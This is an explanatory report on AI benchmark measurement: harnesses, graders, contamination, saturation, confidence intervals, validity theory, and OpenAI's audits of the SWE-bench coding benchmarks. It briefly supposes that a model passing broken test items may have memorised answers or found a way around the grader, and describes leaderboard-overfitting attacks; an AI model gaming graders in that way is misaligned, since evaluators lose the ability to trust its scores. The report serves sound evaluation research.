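# Resistance to New Measurement Standards in AI Benchmarking, and Whether Past Scores Need Re-evaluation

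## What a benchmark score says and how its measurement can change

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarking took hold in the late 1980s. After two decades of promises about machine translation and computer vision, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether any had come true. It began to set specific problems, release public data for developing systems, and score every system on separate data that its developers had not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the method from its early use in funding decisions to today, when a new technique counts as an advance largely if it beats the best previous score.

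Benchmark scores now matter outside research too. Developers advertise new models with them, and Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Yet the tests often turn out to have faults, sometimes after years of published results. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted coding benchmark, after auditing its tasks. How a fault affects published scores depends on which part of the measurement was wrong and what people had concluded from the scores.

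### The parts of a score

GPQA Diamond, one of the simplest current benchmarks, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, each with four possible answers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models, shows that a score of, say, 77% depends on much besides the model.

Everyone who runs a benchmark uses the same items, or questions, but the harness can differ. The harness is the software that presents the items to the model, gives it tools and limits, and collects its answers. For GPQA Diamond, it is little more than a prompt template and a few settings, but the four code libraries that Epoch AI compared all word the prompt differently. Their default temperatures, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model,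 gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test is short enough that this spread could be chance. The usual formula for the standard error, √(s(1−s)/n), gives about three percentage points for a score (s) of 77% on 198 questions (n).

The harness matters far more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model repairs bugs in real software, Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%. The memory limit can also affect the score. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a benchmark of command-line work under six resource settings and describes how a brief spike in memory use can end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

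The grader decides whether an answer passes. For GPQA Diamond, a short program extracts the chosen letter from the reply. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against a set of tests, and for open questions the grader is often a second AI model. Graders can fail for trivial reasons. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after bugs in the grader and tasks were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the 53-point increase.

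A score can also depend on how the evaluator accesses the model. Evaluators reach most models over the internet through some company's servers, and Epoch AI found that some of these companies cut answers short, some return errors that a careless evaluator would count as wrong answers, and one ran gpt-oss identically at all three levels of reasoning effort because the request never reached the model correctly. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported that scores on a simulated customer-service test differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. The developer's safeguards, which block harmful answers, may also be on or off. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, asks evaluators to record whether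 the safeguards were on.

Finally, a summary statistic, usually the average, turns all the passes and fails into one number. Different statistics can give very different numbers for the same behaviour. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding three times in a row (pass^3) is 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 98%. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed fitting an explicit statistical model to the results to estimate how an AI model would do on the wider population of similar questions, and has tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks.

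Once a field accepts a particular combination of items, grader, harness and summary statistic, that combination is its measurement standard.

### What the score should reflect

People care about the score on those 198 questions mainly as evidence of something else, such as scientific reasoning, which is called the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects its construct and not something else. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a construct is turned into a score with GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are the problems, and the grader checks for an exact match with the right answer. A model that reasons well but formats its answer badly can therefore be marked wrong.

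Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and nearly half of those that defined what they measured used a contested definition (of "harmlessness", for example). These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. Correlations between benchmark scores can provide evidence of validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, there is little reason to call any of them a measure of mathematics.

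A valid benchmark can also lose validity through contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases and translations as well as exact copies, and lists the routes: scraped copies of the benchmark, blog posts that discuss solutions, practice sets that resemble the test, and developers who include the items on purpose. The extent varies widely. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers showed four publicly available base models (models not yet trained as assistants) a few items from a benchmark and checked whether they wrote out others. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval together with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

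A benchmark is saturated when nearly all current models score near the top, so that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index. It divides the gap between the best model and the fifth best by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks show saturation. That count depends on the decision to use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, which was meant to stop very large tests from dominating. On a test of 1,000 items with top scores from 90% to 92%, the index is 0.93, "very high", but with all 1,000 items counted it would be 0.09, "low". The paper reports that the alternative hardly changed the order of the benchmarks, but only 18.3% stayed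 in the same category, out of five. Saturation is not always a fault, because if the test was valid, the models may have mastered the task.

### Changing the standard, and what becomes of old scores

A new standard can change any of these parts. It may remove or correct broken items, whose pass or fail result doesn't show whether the model did the task. It may also use a different grader, harness or statistic, or redefine the construct, for example from "does the model refuse harmful requests?" to "would its answers help someone do harm?" Whether evaluators can still use the answers they have already collected depends largely on the kind of change.

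| Change | Example | Can saved answers give the new score? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove items | Drop questions with no right answer | Yes |
| Correct items | Fix the answer key, or reword the question | Yes for the key; no for the wording |
| Replace the grader | Accept "96.12" | Yes, if the full answers survive |
| Change the harness | Allow more memory or other tools | No |
| Change the statistic | Report pass^3 in place of the average | Yes, if every attempt survives |
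| Redefine the construct | Judge harm in place of refusal | Only where the old items bear on the new construct |

Evaluators can sometimes re-score a model by applying the new grader or statistic to its old answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this in its contamination-adjusted score, marking every leaked item wrong while still counting it in the total. A model gets no credit for leaked items it could have solved unaided, so the result is better read as a lower bound than as a corrected score. Even that reading holds only if the leak test caught every leaked item.

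A cruder method requires only the published score. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, rescales old scores when it knows a benchmark's error rate. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its lower three tiers and 40% of those in the top tier. Epoch AI therefore scales those scores up so that the best attainable result counts as full marks. If a model has scores on both the first version and the corrected second version, the index includes only the second score.

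Re-running means giving the model the test again under the new standard. This is the only way to update a score after the harness changes, but it is often impossible. Once a developer retires a model, outsiders cannot query it unless the developer has released the weights. Evaluators also often leave out the prompt and temperature they used, which makes differences between scores hard to explain. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, but Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed. Re-running can also be expensive. Evaluators usually run even GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times per model, and Epoch AI ran it only four times in its comparison of providers to save money. At the extreme, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for one high score on ARC-AGI, a set of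 visual puzzles, according to an estimate that Eriksson and colleagues cite.

Publishers can also leave the old score unchanged and print the new one beside it, as Bean and colleagues recommend for any benchmark that revises an earlier one. Readers can then compare the two scales using models that have both scores. Or publishers can mark the old score as withdrawn, which is honest and takes little work but leaves a gap in the record. An evaluator who kept only the average cannot re-score old results, so much depends on records kept long before anyone finds a fault. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep complete logs with the model version, provider and settings, and to number the versions of a test so that each result can be traced to the version that produced it.

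### Four claims that rest on a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logic of benchmarking as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A. People draw at least four kinds of inference from benchmark scores, and each needs different assumptions.

The simplest claim a score can support is about level, for example that a model answers about 77% of questions of this sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together sufficient for such a claim: the test items are independent of the model, they are drawn at random from one population, and there are enough of them. Contamination violates the independence condition.

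A ranking of models can remain correct even when errors make the scores themselves inaccurate, provided the errors affect all models about equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared results on original and paraphrased items for 47 public models and found this pattern, with rare exceptions that the method could detect. An exception could be large, because the share of leaked HumanEval items differs greatly between ERNIE and DeepSeek, although a share of leaked items does not by itself show a gain in score. Rankings require the same grader for every model, even if each model is allowed its own best prompt.

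Claims about a trend compare scores over time, so the scores must be measured by the same standard. They also need a scale on which a one-point gain means the same thing everywhere, which few benchmarks have. Anthropic notes that near the ceiling, large improvements in capability produce small increases in score. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an informal post whose author disclaims any background in statistics, goes further and argues that slopes and turning points in graphs of scores over time are meaningless unless the scores have natural units. That seems right for the exact shape of a curve, but less so for whether models improved at all. Contamination also distorts trends. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that apparent progress on a leaked benchmark diverges from progress in the underlying skill.

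Last, a score may support the claim that a model has crossed a threshold, such as one above which a regulator or the developer's own policy requires extra precautions. Here an error matters only if the score is near the threshold, but then it can matter a great deal.

Regrading can change some claims about scores and leave others intact. In an invented example, last year's best model scored 60%, two current models score 74% and 78%, and a policy sets a threshold of 75%. A stricter grader then lowers each score by six points. All three original scores were wrong, and the one model that had passed the threshold is now below it, but the ranking and the 18-point gain over the year are unchanged. If the grader had lowered only the top model's score by six points, the two current models would have switched places.

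### What counts as resistance

From here on, resistance means continuing to use an old standard after someone has published evidence that a new one's scores reflect the construct more closely. The term does not imply bad faith. People may have reasoned objections to the new standard: switching would break comparison with earlier scores, the new grader may have errors of its own, or the old standard's fault is too small to affect the ranking they need. They may also keep the old standard out of habit, because the harness is already installed and readers expect the familiar column in the table, or out of self-interest, because their model scores better on it. Eriksson and colleagues find in their review of about 110 critical studies that record scores often take priority over wider concerns because of commercial and competitive pressures.

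Readers can't tell from an old benchmark in a new results table why the developer kept using it, and some evidence weighs against assuming self-interest. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for leading models of 2023 to 2025 with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely, so systematic overstatement seems rare. However, this comparison only tests whether developers report accurately on a given benchmark, and a developer can report accurately on a test it chose for its flattering results. Sometimes there is also no agreed replacement for the old standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published as draft guidance in January 2026, described consistent practices in the field as "only beginning to emerge".

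## When a changed standard undoes an old score, in theory

Suppose an audit finds that 30% of a benchmark's items are broken. Readers then know that something is wrong with the old scores, but not how far off they are or in which direction, because that depends on how each model did on the broken items.

### What broken items do to a score

Let b be the share of broken items, p a model's pass rate on the sound items, and q its pass rate on the broken ones. The published score S is a weighted average of the two rates:

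S = (1 − b)p + bq

If the publisher removes the broken items, the new score is p, so the score changes by p − S = b(p − q). When a grader rejects correct answers, q is lower than p and the old score was too low. When a grader accepts wrong answers, the old score was probably too high. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) describes an extreme case in its authors' own software for evaluating AI agents, where a mismatch between two programs caused every script failure to be recorded as a success. If p and q are equal, the score doesn't change, however many items are broken.

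q is often unknown at first, but it must be between 0 and 1, so p must be between (S − b)/(1 − b) and S/(1 − b). For an old score of 60%, p is between 43% and 86% if 30% of the items are broken, but between 58% and 63% if only 5% are. Epoch AI's practice of scaling old scores up gives the top of this range, because it assumes that no model passed a broken item.

Rankings follow a different rule. Here are two invented models on a benchmark with b = 0.3:

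| Model | Sound items (p) | Broken items (q) | Old score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.645 |

B leads on the old score by 5.5 points, yet A is better on every item that measures anything. Subtracting one score from the other shows why:

S_A − S_B = (1 − b)(p_A − p_B) + b(q_A − q_B)

If both models had the same q, the second term would vanish, so the old gap would be 70% of the real one and the order would be right. The ranking reverses only if B's q exceeds A's by more than (p_A − p_B)(1 − b)/b. In this example, 12 points would be enough, and B's advantage on the broken items is 30. If only 5% of items were broken, B would need an advantage of more than 95 points on them to overtake A.

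### Why contamination makes the difference

Contamination can easily produce such a gap in q. A common fault in coding benchmarks is a test that checks for something the task description omits, such as a particular function name. A model that works from the description will usually fail, however good its code, but one that saw the reference solution in training can reproduce the name and pass. On a sound item, a capable model can pass whether or not it has seen the answer.

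When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it reported that every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that gains "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time".

Removing the broken items doesn't remove the contamination. If model B had seen the whole benchmark, part of its 75% on the sound items may also come from memory. B's cleaned score would then be more accurate than its original score but still too high, and A's real lead would be larger than five points.

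Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no coding leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail: the audit results, the hidden requirements, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score is especially useful because a reader who has S, p and b can solve for q. For model B, q = (0.645 − 0.7 × 0.75)/0.3 = 0.40. A model that passes 40% of the items its rivals almost always fail has probably either seen the answers or found a way around the grader.

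### How much of a difference could be chance

Even a benchmark with no broken items is only a sample of the possible questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from an unlimited population of similar ones. The usual standard error for a score p on n items is then √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

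On a set of 43 items, about the size of FrontierMath's hardest tier, each item counts for 2.3 percentage points. A score of 80% has a standard error of 6.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 92%. For a score of 50%, the interval is about 35% to 65%.

For tests this small, even those intervals are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of evaluations in which the model's true pass rate was known. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when pass rates are near 0% or 100%. It gives a model that passes 43 out of 43 a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty about its true pass rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem, or a simple Bayesian interval.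 For 43 out of 43, the Wilson interval runs from 92% to 100%.

Removing broken items shortens the test, which adds some noise. Dropping 30% of the items raises the standard error by about a fifth, from 6.1 to 7.3 points in the 80% example. The extra noise is worth accepting when the broken items had shifted the score by 21 points, as they did for model A, but not when they had shifted it by only one.

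Comparing two models takes more questions than people tend to expect. If A and B answered separate sets of questions, each would have to answer about 530 for their five-point difference on sound questions to be statistically significant. When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing their results question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong and much of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, about 270 questions would be enough. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not statistically significant.

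A score is less certain when test questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Accounting for this tripled the standard error in Miller's data, from 0.44 to 1.34.

When evaluators re-score old answers, any change in the score comes from the new grader, unless that grader is an AI model that varies from run to run. Re-running the test adds random variation, which evaluators can reduce by asking each question several times. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, Miller shows that four answers per question halve the variance of the score, but that no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

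All of this assumes that the items are roughly a random sample. Benchmark designers usually pick the items for a hard benchmark by hand, so the true uncertainty about wider ability is larger than any of these intervals. Adding items does not change the size of the error b(p − q).

### Validity belongs to the inference

An audit of a benchmark raises the question of whether its old scores are still valid. Psychologists and education researchers have argued for decades about what validity means for tests of people, and Freiesleben and Zezulka bring the debate to AI benchmarks. On the correspondence account, validity is a property of the test, and a test is valid if the construct it is meant to measure causes its results. On the argument-based account, associated with the education researcher Michael Kane, only the inferences drawn from a score can be valid or invalid.

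Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two accounts compatible but use Kane's, which has four steps. A researcher states the intended inference, lists the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. The last step matters most here because it makes a fault in a benchmark a reason to claim less, but not necessarily to discard the score.

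They also split a broad claim into smaller inferences, each of which can fail separately. Generalisation is the inference from the benchmark's items to new items of the same sort, extrapolation is from one benchmark to others, and conceptualisation is from benchmarks to the task itself. Broken items can leave generalisation intact, because if the same team wrote another 500 items in the same careless way, model B would again score about 64.5%. But that score would not support the conclusion that B is better at the task.

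For the four kinds of claim that people base on scores, the formula gives four different tests:

| Claim | Broken items undo it when |
|---|---|
| Level: the model can do about this share of such tasks | b(p − q) is larger than the error the reader can tolerate |
| Ranking: model B is better than model A | B's advantage on the broken items outweighs A's on the sound ones |
| Trend: newer models are better | the rise in the score comes from q and not from p |
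| Threshold: the model has crossed a line | the line lies between S and p |

Contamination tends to grow as a benchmark ages, which can exaggerate how much models have improved. Suppose 30% of items are broken, and over two years the best pass rate rises from 50% to 60% on sound items and from 10% to 70% on broken ones. The published score rises 25 points, from 38% to 63%, although the models improved by only 10 points.

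Sampling error makes all four tests in the table less clear-cut, since nobody knows p or q exactly.

Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that the procedure is demanding and that even stating the intended inference can be difficult. Many publishers of old scores also never said what the scores were supposed to show, so a later reader has to guess which claim to check. The correspondence account is still useful to whoever repairs the benchmark, because that person needs to know which items respond to the skill and which don't.

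### Do rankings survive better than levels?

If rankings usually hold when a standard changes, there is much less to re-evaluate. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is the best-known defender of the view that they do. He believes benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). But his essay for the institute, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, argues that accuracy figures don't replicate from one dataset to another while rankings do to a surprising degree, which makes rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

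Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind the rise of deep learning in the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the same instructions for choosing them. They then tested models spanning a decade on the new set.

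Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which the paper equates to about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Sampling error was too small to explain it, at about one point either way for 10,000 images. Researchers might have tuned their models to the old test set, but then the newest models should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than older ones. The remaining explanation was that the new images differed from the old ones. To check, the team drew three test sets from the same pool of photographs, changing only how many workers had to agree that an image matched its label. All the labels were correct, but average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest set and the hardest.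 Accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends heavily on how much agreement is required when selecting the images.

Later studies used tests less like the original. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite work in which 16 ImageNet models kept almost the same order on other image tasks. For ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of noisy web images, researchers trained six important model designs from scratch and found the same ranking as on ImageNet. Changing the metric can shrink the gaps between models, though, as happened when graders accepted several labels for an image that showed several things.

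This is a serious argument for leaving an old ranking alone, but it has limits. Rankings are least reliable at the top, where people care about them most. On the new ImageNet test, the old leader fell to third and the old fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2%, so the change in order means very little.

A ranking can also be wrong for the same reasons as a score. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) makes this point about programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. One system, LinkAppend, beat another, LingMess, on four of five outside test sets, but LingMess won on the fifth, LitBank. LitBank marks only some types of mention, and LingMess generally finds fewer mentions, so LingMess may have won there because its weakness happened to match the labelling rules.

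Language models pose a larger problem, because developers train them on very different data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks on average put about one pair of models in four in opposite orders. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of only 0.55.

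The team then gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's own practice data before testing. Average agreement rose to 0.76, or about one disagreement in eight, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the original disagreement arose because some models had seen more test-like material than others.

That fits the formula. ImageNet models of the 2010s mostly learned from one shared training set, so no model had a special advantage on the flawed items and the ranking held. Language models have no such shared starting point, and q can vary widely between them. But the remedy requires access to train each model, and it measures what a model could do after preparation, not what it does when a user first opens it. The study also covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

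The result also concerns different benchmarks, and correcting a benchmark is a smaller change than replacing it. In the earlier comparison of original and paraphrased items for 47 public models, the order rarely changed. An old ranking is probably still right for most pairs of models after a correction. The exceptions are models that scored close together or had unusual exposure to the test.

Combined rankings are more fragile. Hardt notes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the leaders, even though the leaders themselves are unchanged.

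### Using the same test for years

Statistics textbooks recommend holding a test set back until the final evaluation, because every published score gives developers a hint about what works on those items. Benchmark users have instead reused the same test sets and published the scores for decades. If these hints accumulated, old leaderboards would be worthless even if no items were broken and no answers had leaked.

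For a long time, the evidence about reusing test sets was reassuring. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite the ImageNet result and an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. They also describe the leading explanation, by Avrim Blum and Hardt, that developers mostly react to results that clearly beat the record and ignore the rest, so they learn little about the test set. If developers behave this way, the necessary test size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

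Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports many criteria, because a model can then be "best" in many ways and each new best reveals something about the test set. In the worst case, once the number of criteria reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of submissions, the test size needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. The theory leaves out constant factors, so these are not counts of items.

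Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real language-model benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two existing models, then combined the rules that scored well on the leaderboard. On average, the combined rule ranked first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall average, this happened in 49% of trials. But the attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

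Picking the best of several attempts is a more common risk. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before publicly releasing one, which ranked second. If 27 variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score among them will be about two standard errors too high on average. A rival that submits once doesn't get this advantage. Removing it would require new test items or new votes, because regrading the old answers wouldn't undo the luck that helped determine which variant the company published.

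Leaks are a separate danger from reuse, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) ranks them as the most important one. It proposes treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone has put its data online or sent it to a model. Most evaluators would find this rule too strict. It would also complicate re-evaluation, because a corrected benchmark that someone had already run on an outside company's model would count as leaked before anyone had finished re-running the older models on it.

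### Expiry dates for scores

Gilda and Gilda propose reporting each score with its scope (the task, language, type of model and date), a grade for the strength of the evidence, and a validity window after which someone should evaluate the model again. Crowdsourced ratings might stay valid for weeks, a controlled study with human judges for months, and a mathematical proof forever. An expired score would count as "uncertain, not disproved".

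The theoretical case that a changed standard can undo an old score rests on contamination. Gilda and Gilda cite an estimate that leaks make a fixed public test's scores meaningless after six to twelve months. They did not measure the decay themselves, and their numerical example, a re-ranking of the HELM leaderboard, is about how to average scores, so the suggested windows are guesses.

They raise an objection to their own idea, which is that teams might re-run a benchmark only to make their results look fresh. They reply that re-running a test renews its date but doesn't raise the maximum reliability its type of evidence can earn. On their scale, answers graded by an AI judge or by crowd workers can never earn a reliability above 0.70, while a controlled human study can reach 0.95.

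That answer is only partly convincing. It stops a team from overstating weak evidence, but the team can still make stale evidence look current by re-running the same items. A re-run doesn't change the share of broken items, and if the answers have leaked since the first run, a retrained model will pass more of them. The newer score would then be weaker evidence than the old one, despite its later expiry date.

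A fixed date is also a poor guide to when a particular claim about a score stops being reliable. Answers that leak in 2026 can't have helped a model whose training ended in 2023, so its old score still describes how it did on those items, but the score is no longer safe to compare with those of newer models that may have seen the answers. Broken items, by contrast, distorted the score from the start. An audit or a confirmed leak would be a better trigger for re-evaluation than a date, although someone would have to keep auditing the items and checking for leaks.

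## Audits of the test questions

Correcting an old score requires both the share of broken items, b, and the model's pass rate on them, q. Auditors usually publish only b. In 2026 OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and reported that many of their items reject correct answers. Limits on q can also be calculated from OpenAI's figures.

### SWE-bench Verified

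Each problem in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes its own fix. The grader then runs hidden tests, some to check that the bug is gone and others to check that everything else still works. The project's developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works just as well can fail them. OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

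By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the test problems were responsible. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem separately, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

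In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular implementation. One problem calls for a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the description doesn't mention. A working patch fails if it gives the function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't include. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

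The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. That is still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI continues to quote that estimate on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If nobody can solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge of the tests, the highest score a model can fairly earn is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The leading score of 80.9% was about 14 problems below that. A model that scored 80.9% without passing any of the 82 would have solved 97% of the sound problems, leaving the benchmark little room to measure further improvement.

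But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, a model that passed them and scored 80.9% overall would have solved about 89% of the sound problems. Anthropic later reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a score that requires passing at least 51 of the 82, and argued that memorisation did not explain the improvement. If that is right, either the model was good at guessing what the tests required or some of the 82 were fairer than OpenAI's engineers thought.

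OpenAI found signs of memorisation in every model it probed. One problem, from the web framework Django, needs a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter was added in about Django 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three had memorised parts of some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix for a problem when given only its identification code. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

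OpenAI published examples from this experiment but no count of leaked items for each model, so it shows that answers had leaked but not how many points the leaks added to scores. OpenAI stopped reporting its own Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method had found fewer and milder leaks.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic programming tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit results to 8 July 2026, the week OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol.

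OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a benchmark with 731 tasks. An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers looked at each task and formed an opinion before reading the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. The other 445 tasks were checked only by the filter, so any faults it missed are not in these counts.

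Many of the faults, such as tests that were too strict or that checked for unstated requirements, had also appeared in Verified. Some task descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites an example in which the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two. Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1%.

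OpenAI retracted its recommendation of February and named no replacement, asking instead for new benchmarks built by experienced developers.

### How models pass broken tasks

A model that scores 80.3% on 731 tasks fails 144 of them. If 30% of the tasks (about 219) are broken, the model passed at least 75 of the broken ones, or about a third of them, even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks.

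The minimum has since risen. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting site, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, gives a score of 93.0%, which leaves only 51 failures.

| Broken tasks | Fewest passed at 80.3% | Fewest passed at 93.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (agents' count) | 56 (28%) | 149 (75%) |
| 219 (30% estimate) | 75 (34%) | 168 (77%) |
| 249 (engineers' count) | 105 (42%) | 198 (80%) |

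The real numbers are probably higher, because these minimums are calculated as if the model solved every sound task. If the model that scored 80.3% solved only 90% of the sound tasks, it passed 126 of the 219 broken ones.

This rules out Epoch AI's method of scaling up old scores, which would turn 80.3% into 115% if 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.

Lenient tests explain only some of the passes. By the engineers' figures, about 69 of the 249 broken tasks were mainly too lenient. Even if the model that scored 93.0% passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 129 of the other 180, most of which were too strict, vague or misleading.

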